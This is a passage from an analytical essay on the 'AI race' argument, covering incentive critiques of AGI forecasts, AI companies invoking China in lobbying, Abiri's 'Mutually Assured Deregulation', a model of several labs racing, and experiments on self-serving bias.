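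She also compared the fear of an "AI gap" to the fear of a missile gap and the alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation project. As she described the build-first argument, the rival might be DeepMind or China, and "we" also have to discuss strategy in private so that rivals don't get the wrong ideas. She thought these claims rested more on scary stories than on evidence.

Her most original point was that anyone who says others will build weapons and kill us with them is also claiming a moral right to resources and to build weapons in response. Someone who exaggerates the threat also exaggerates those rights. A community that keeps hearing exaggerated threats also gets worse at noticing real ones.

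Scott Alexander, who later disputed Taylor's account of her time around MIRI, objected to the word "scam". He thought it blurred the difference between a swindler and an honest person with an unconscious bias, and that people would rightly take offence. Taylor answered that she didn't know how aware the fraudster Bernie Madoff had been of his own lies, but he had run a pyramid scheme either way. Her reply is fair about the effects of a false claim but less convincing as a defence of the word, since most readers take "scam" to mean deliberate fraud.

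Alexander's more important objection was that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards late forecasts, or about almost any opinion. Most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for nonprofits, so business optimism couldn't explain their views. Another commenter thought the bias in AI research ran the other way. Researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, and considered late forecasts more respectable. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis had both said in 2018 that AGI was nowhere close.

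Nonprofits also have incentives. A third commenter pointed out that universities and think tanks are in the business of giving advice, and that a technology with great opportunities and great risks increases demand for their advice. Taylor agreed that an analysis could include pressure towards mainstream opinions, but denied that she could have written an equally strong essay for the other side.

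The essay's doubts about near AGI have held up poorly. Taylor wrote that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for near AGI had merit. Seven years later, many researchers expect AGI within a decade, which would roughly fit the forecast that her colleague called a lie. Sarah Constantin, a writer who had commented in 2019 that an AI crash was inevitable, returned to the discussion six years later to say that she had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects. She added that the people promoting AI in 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that others underrated it.

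Her retrospective illustrates why motives can't refute an argument. Incentives help predict what people will say, but whether they are right depends on the technology. Taylor's account of what people can gain by naming a feared rival has held up much better.

### What companies have used the race to ask for

In 2017, Altman claimed to intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project". According to Transformer, he also said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he answered "I've heard things", according to Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. All three accounts retell a single New Yorker investigation,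 so they do not confirm one another.

Landymore writes that the official who looked into the claim concluded Altman had made it up, but the official is quoted as saying that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", which is a weaker claim. China published its national AI plan that July, and Altman may have been repeating a garbled rumour. But he was asking for billions based on a claim he apparently couldn't support.

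The New Yorker also described a "countries plan" that OpenAI's leaders discussed in 2017. Page Hedley, an ethics and policy adviser, had presented ways to avoid an AI arms race. Greg Brockman reportedly proposed that OpenAI instead play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, described the idea as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation had to fund OpenAI because it was dangerous not to. In PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous" and says its staff only discussed, in general terms, how to encourage cooperation between nations. The New Yorker says it reviewed documents from the time and that the leaders dropped the plan after employees talked of quitting.

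If the New Yorker's account is right, this plan is the clearest case of trying to make money by creating the rivalry that advocates of building AGI first treat as inevitable.

Altman also used a prediction that AGI was near to win political support. Days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he told Trump by phone that the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's term, according to three people familiar with the call cited by The Japan Times (2025). At the time, Altman was preparing an announcement that would put OpenAI at the centre of the new government's AI plans.

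The next month the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. In a submission dated 13 March, OpenAI (2025) connected each of its main requests to China:

| What OpenAI asked for | How it brought in China |
|---|---|
| Relief from state laws such as California's SB 1047, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government | State laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones |
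| A right to train models on copyrighted work | Without it, "the race for AI is effectively over" |
| Tax credits, loans, government guarantees and faster permits for data centres | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects that Beijing backs |
| Quicker government purchases of AI, and money for custom national security models | China has ambitious targets for AI in its own government and armed forces |

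Some of these points are reasonable. A state law is harder to enforce against a company in Hangzhou, for example. But the copyright request would have helped OpenAI even without competition from China, because newspapers and authors were already suing the company over its training data. The submission describes AGI as approaching and doesn't discuss how people might lose control of it, although that danger was OpenAI's original reason for wanting a careful party to build AGI first.

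The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #11*, accused OpenAI of "full jingoism in the first paragraph" and found Anthropic's submission more thoughtful, though timid about the largest risks. Not every OpenAI proposal served its own interest, however. It suggested requiring AI companies to give public universities meaningful amounts of computing power. When OpenAI (2025) asked that October for more American power generation, it based its case on figures that anyone can check: China added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 and the United States 51.

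Other companies had used China in the same way for years. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018 after a privacy scandal, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for the most powerful models, arguing that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He said he objected because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, so the China argument may have had little effect on him.

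Defence contractors had the most direct interest. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Transformer presents such warnings as preceding large contracts, including a $249 million Pentagon deal for Scale AI and up to $10 billion for Palantir, but Scale AI won its deal in 2022, the year before Wang testified. The contracts show what the company stood to gain, but do not establish that the warnings led to them.

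Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that people could get anything done by attaching the word China to it. Transformer also has interests here, which it discloses. Its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

The law professor Abiri (2025) gives the most detailed critique of this lobbying in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race and "tidy up later". The belief makes sense only if three things are true: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow companies down enough to matter, and arriving first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

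Abiri cites a public ranking, in which users compare chatbots' answers, as evidence against a lasting lead. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 per cent in January 2024 and by 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though American companies attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese companies only $9.3 billion. This is good evidence that money alone doesn't preserve a lead in chatbots, but like the other records of short leads, it doesn't show what would happen once AI did most AI research.

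Abiri's evidence on the cost of rules comes largely from research on environmental regulation, which generally finds small effects on competitiveness. He adds that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. But he also explains the Regulation Sacrifice by the interests it serves, saying that companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. These claims fit together awkwardly, because if good rules cost companies little and even help them, companies have less to gain by lobbying against them. Perhaps the rules help the industry but hurt its leaders, or perhaps executives misjudge their own interests, but Abiri would need to show which.

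He finds a narrower version of the same reasoning in China. In 2023 Beijing dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI but kept security reviews and political censorship. Chinese officials and scientists also describe AI as a high ground that great powers are fighting over. He warns that the evidence about their motives is more circumstantial than for the United States, because their deliberations are secret.

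The argument doesn't always succeed. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned of losing to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### When the claim costs the speaker something

Nvidia, which sells chips, argues that America wins by selling them to the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers who want to buy those chips, argues that America wins by keeping them from China. These policies are opposites, but each suits the company that argues for it. A reader who judged them only by motive would therefore have to dismiss both, although at least one of them may be good policy.

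Cases in which people gave something up for their beliefs are more informative. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership and estimated the lost revenue at the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The decision also benefited Anthropic by keeping Claude away from competitors who might copy it, but a company that only pretended to fear China would probably have kept the customers. Musk supported SB 1047 even though it would have applied to his own AI company.

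Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who expected AGI soon, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. He believed he would lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later let former employees keep theirs. His refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said about the danger, but it is not evidence for or against his forecast. It also counts against the case for OpenAI building AGI first, because he left over lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly.

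### Several laboratories, each the most careful

If five laboratories each join the race because each believes it is the most careful, at most one of them is right. Something like this has happened. OpenAI's founders didn't trust Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, Musk started xAI in 2023 partly because he thought the existing laboratories were unsafe, and Sutskever left OpenAI to build superintelligence at his own company, Safe Superintelligence.

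The break-even condition shows how much harm this can do. Take three laboratories with an equal chance of winning, and suppose that each one's presence costs five percentage points by hurrying the others. Each believes that its own victory would be 20 points more likely to end well than a rival's. It therefore expects to gain a third of 20, or 6.7 points, and joins. The real figures, again invented, are less flattering:

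| Laboratory | Chance of a good outcome if it wins | Average for its two rivals | Real gain from its joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 52.5% | 2.5 points |
| B | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| C | 50% | 57.5% | −2.5 points |

All three laboratories do more harm than good, including A, which was right that it was the most careful but wrong about how much more careful it was. The gains in the last column add up to zero because one laboratory's advantage is another's disadvantage, and they would do so with any figures as long as the laboratories had equal chances of winning. The only net effect is therefore the harm from hurrying.

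The result changes if there is a reckless rival who will race regardless. If this fourth competitor's victory would end well only 10 per cent of the time, and all four have an equal chance of winning, the gains become 5.4 points for A, about 3.8 for B and 2.1 for C. All three are now better than the average of their rivals, so each can think so without contradiction. But only A's gain exceeds the five-point loss. A defender can therefore avoid the symmetry problem by claiming to be better than the likely winner, without claiming to be the best. Anthropic publicly makes this kind of case. The defender still has to show that such a reckless rival exists, and that the careful laboratories already in the race aren't enough.

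### Experiments on self-serving judgement

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed in 1995 that being given a role can quickly change how a person reads evidence. They gave pairs of participants the same 27 pages about a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Both predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy, and then tried to negotiate a settlement. When participants learned their roles before reading, the two sides' predictions differed by about $18,500, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the predictions differed by about $6,900, and 6 per cent of pairs failed to settle.

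The researchers assigned the roles at random and paid people to be accurate, so neither prior opinions nor deliberate exaggeration can easily explain the difference. The experiment is also relevant to premise 6, because people who had read the evidence from their own side's point of view found it harder to agree.

Experience gives limited protection against this bias. In 2002, Max Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore reported a study in which 139 professional auditors judged whether a company's accounts followed the rules. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were 30 per cent more likely to approve the accounts than those who imagined working for an outside firm that did business with it.

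People also overrate their own morals. Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay (2017) asked 270 adults to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits. Nearly everyone rated themselves as more moral than average, by more than the researchers could justify from what people know about themselves and others. In another study, 79 prisoners in England rated themselves as kinder, more honest and more trustworthy than the average member of the public, and as equally law-abiding.

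Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) compared such beliefs with behaviour. Five weeks before a charity sale at Cornell University, 83 per cent of students predicted that they would buy a daffodil, and they thought 56 per cent of their peers would. After the sale, 43 per cent said they had bought one. The students' prediction about their peers was more accurate than the one about themselves. A laboratory that promises to use its lead for safety might likewise predict its own behaviour better by asking what it would expect from a competitor in its position.

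These results apply only partly to companies and governments. The experiments were short and the stakes were small, and an organisation can correct individual bias by appointing critics or paying outsiders to look for mistakes. But staff who doubt that the company is more careful than its rivals tend to leave or never apply, and a board is likely to promote managers whose sincere views suit its plans. This selection can lead a company to a self-serving conclusion even if every employee reasons fairly.

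Governments also have biases about their enemies. Abiri cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon, who argue that most known biases in judging conflicts push leaders towards confrontation. In one experiment they discuss, Jewish Israelis thought worse of a peace plan written by their own government when researchers told them it came from the Palestinians. American and Chinese officials might make the same mistake when reading each other's proposals to slow AI.

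### Telling sincere use from convenient use

Since motives are hard to see, it is more useful to examine how someone uses the claim. A sincere speaker should be able to say what evidence would make them drop it. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI treated the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as proof that America's lead was narrow and shrinking, and therefore as a reason for lighter rules. If R1 had been poor, a company could have cited America's wide lead as proof that light rules worked. A claim doesn't support a request that would be the same either way. A laboratory could avoid this problem by announcing in advance what it would do if, for example, inspectors found no large Chinese training runs for a year.

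Another test of the argument is whether the speaker would accept it from a rival. On the first page of the same submission, OpenAI quoted with approval the American policy of sustaining "global dominance" in AI and warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. A Chinese company could swap the names and ask Beijing for the same favours. Defenders of the national version can reasonably reply that a democracy, unlike a one-party state, can remove leaders who misuse AGI. An American laboratory racing another American laboratory can't give that reply. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival passed this test in principle, but OpenAI never applied it to any rival.

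An act that requires a sacrifice is better evidence than a statement. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman said he suspected that progress on alignment and safety would set OpenAI's pace "from here on". He said it as the company was releasing its most powerful model, so the remark had not yet required any sacrifice. The OpenAI employees who talked of quitting over the countries plan were risking their jobs, and they apparently changed the company's mind. But a company may give up a small market to win a larger government contract, so the act has to leave the company worse off after counting everything it gets in return.

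The last question is who checks the facts. People often avoid information that would make a profitable choice uncomfortable. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007) let participants choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When participants could see that taking $6 would leave another person with $1 instead of $5, 74 per cent took $5. When they had to click a button to see the effect on the other person, 44 per cent didn't click, although clicking was free. A company that depends on a race has a similar reason not to look closely at its rivals. In 2017 the officials whom Altman asked for money looked into his claim themselves and did not give him the money.
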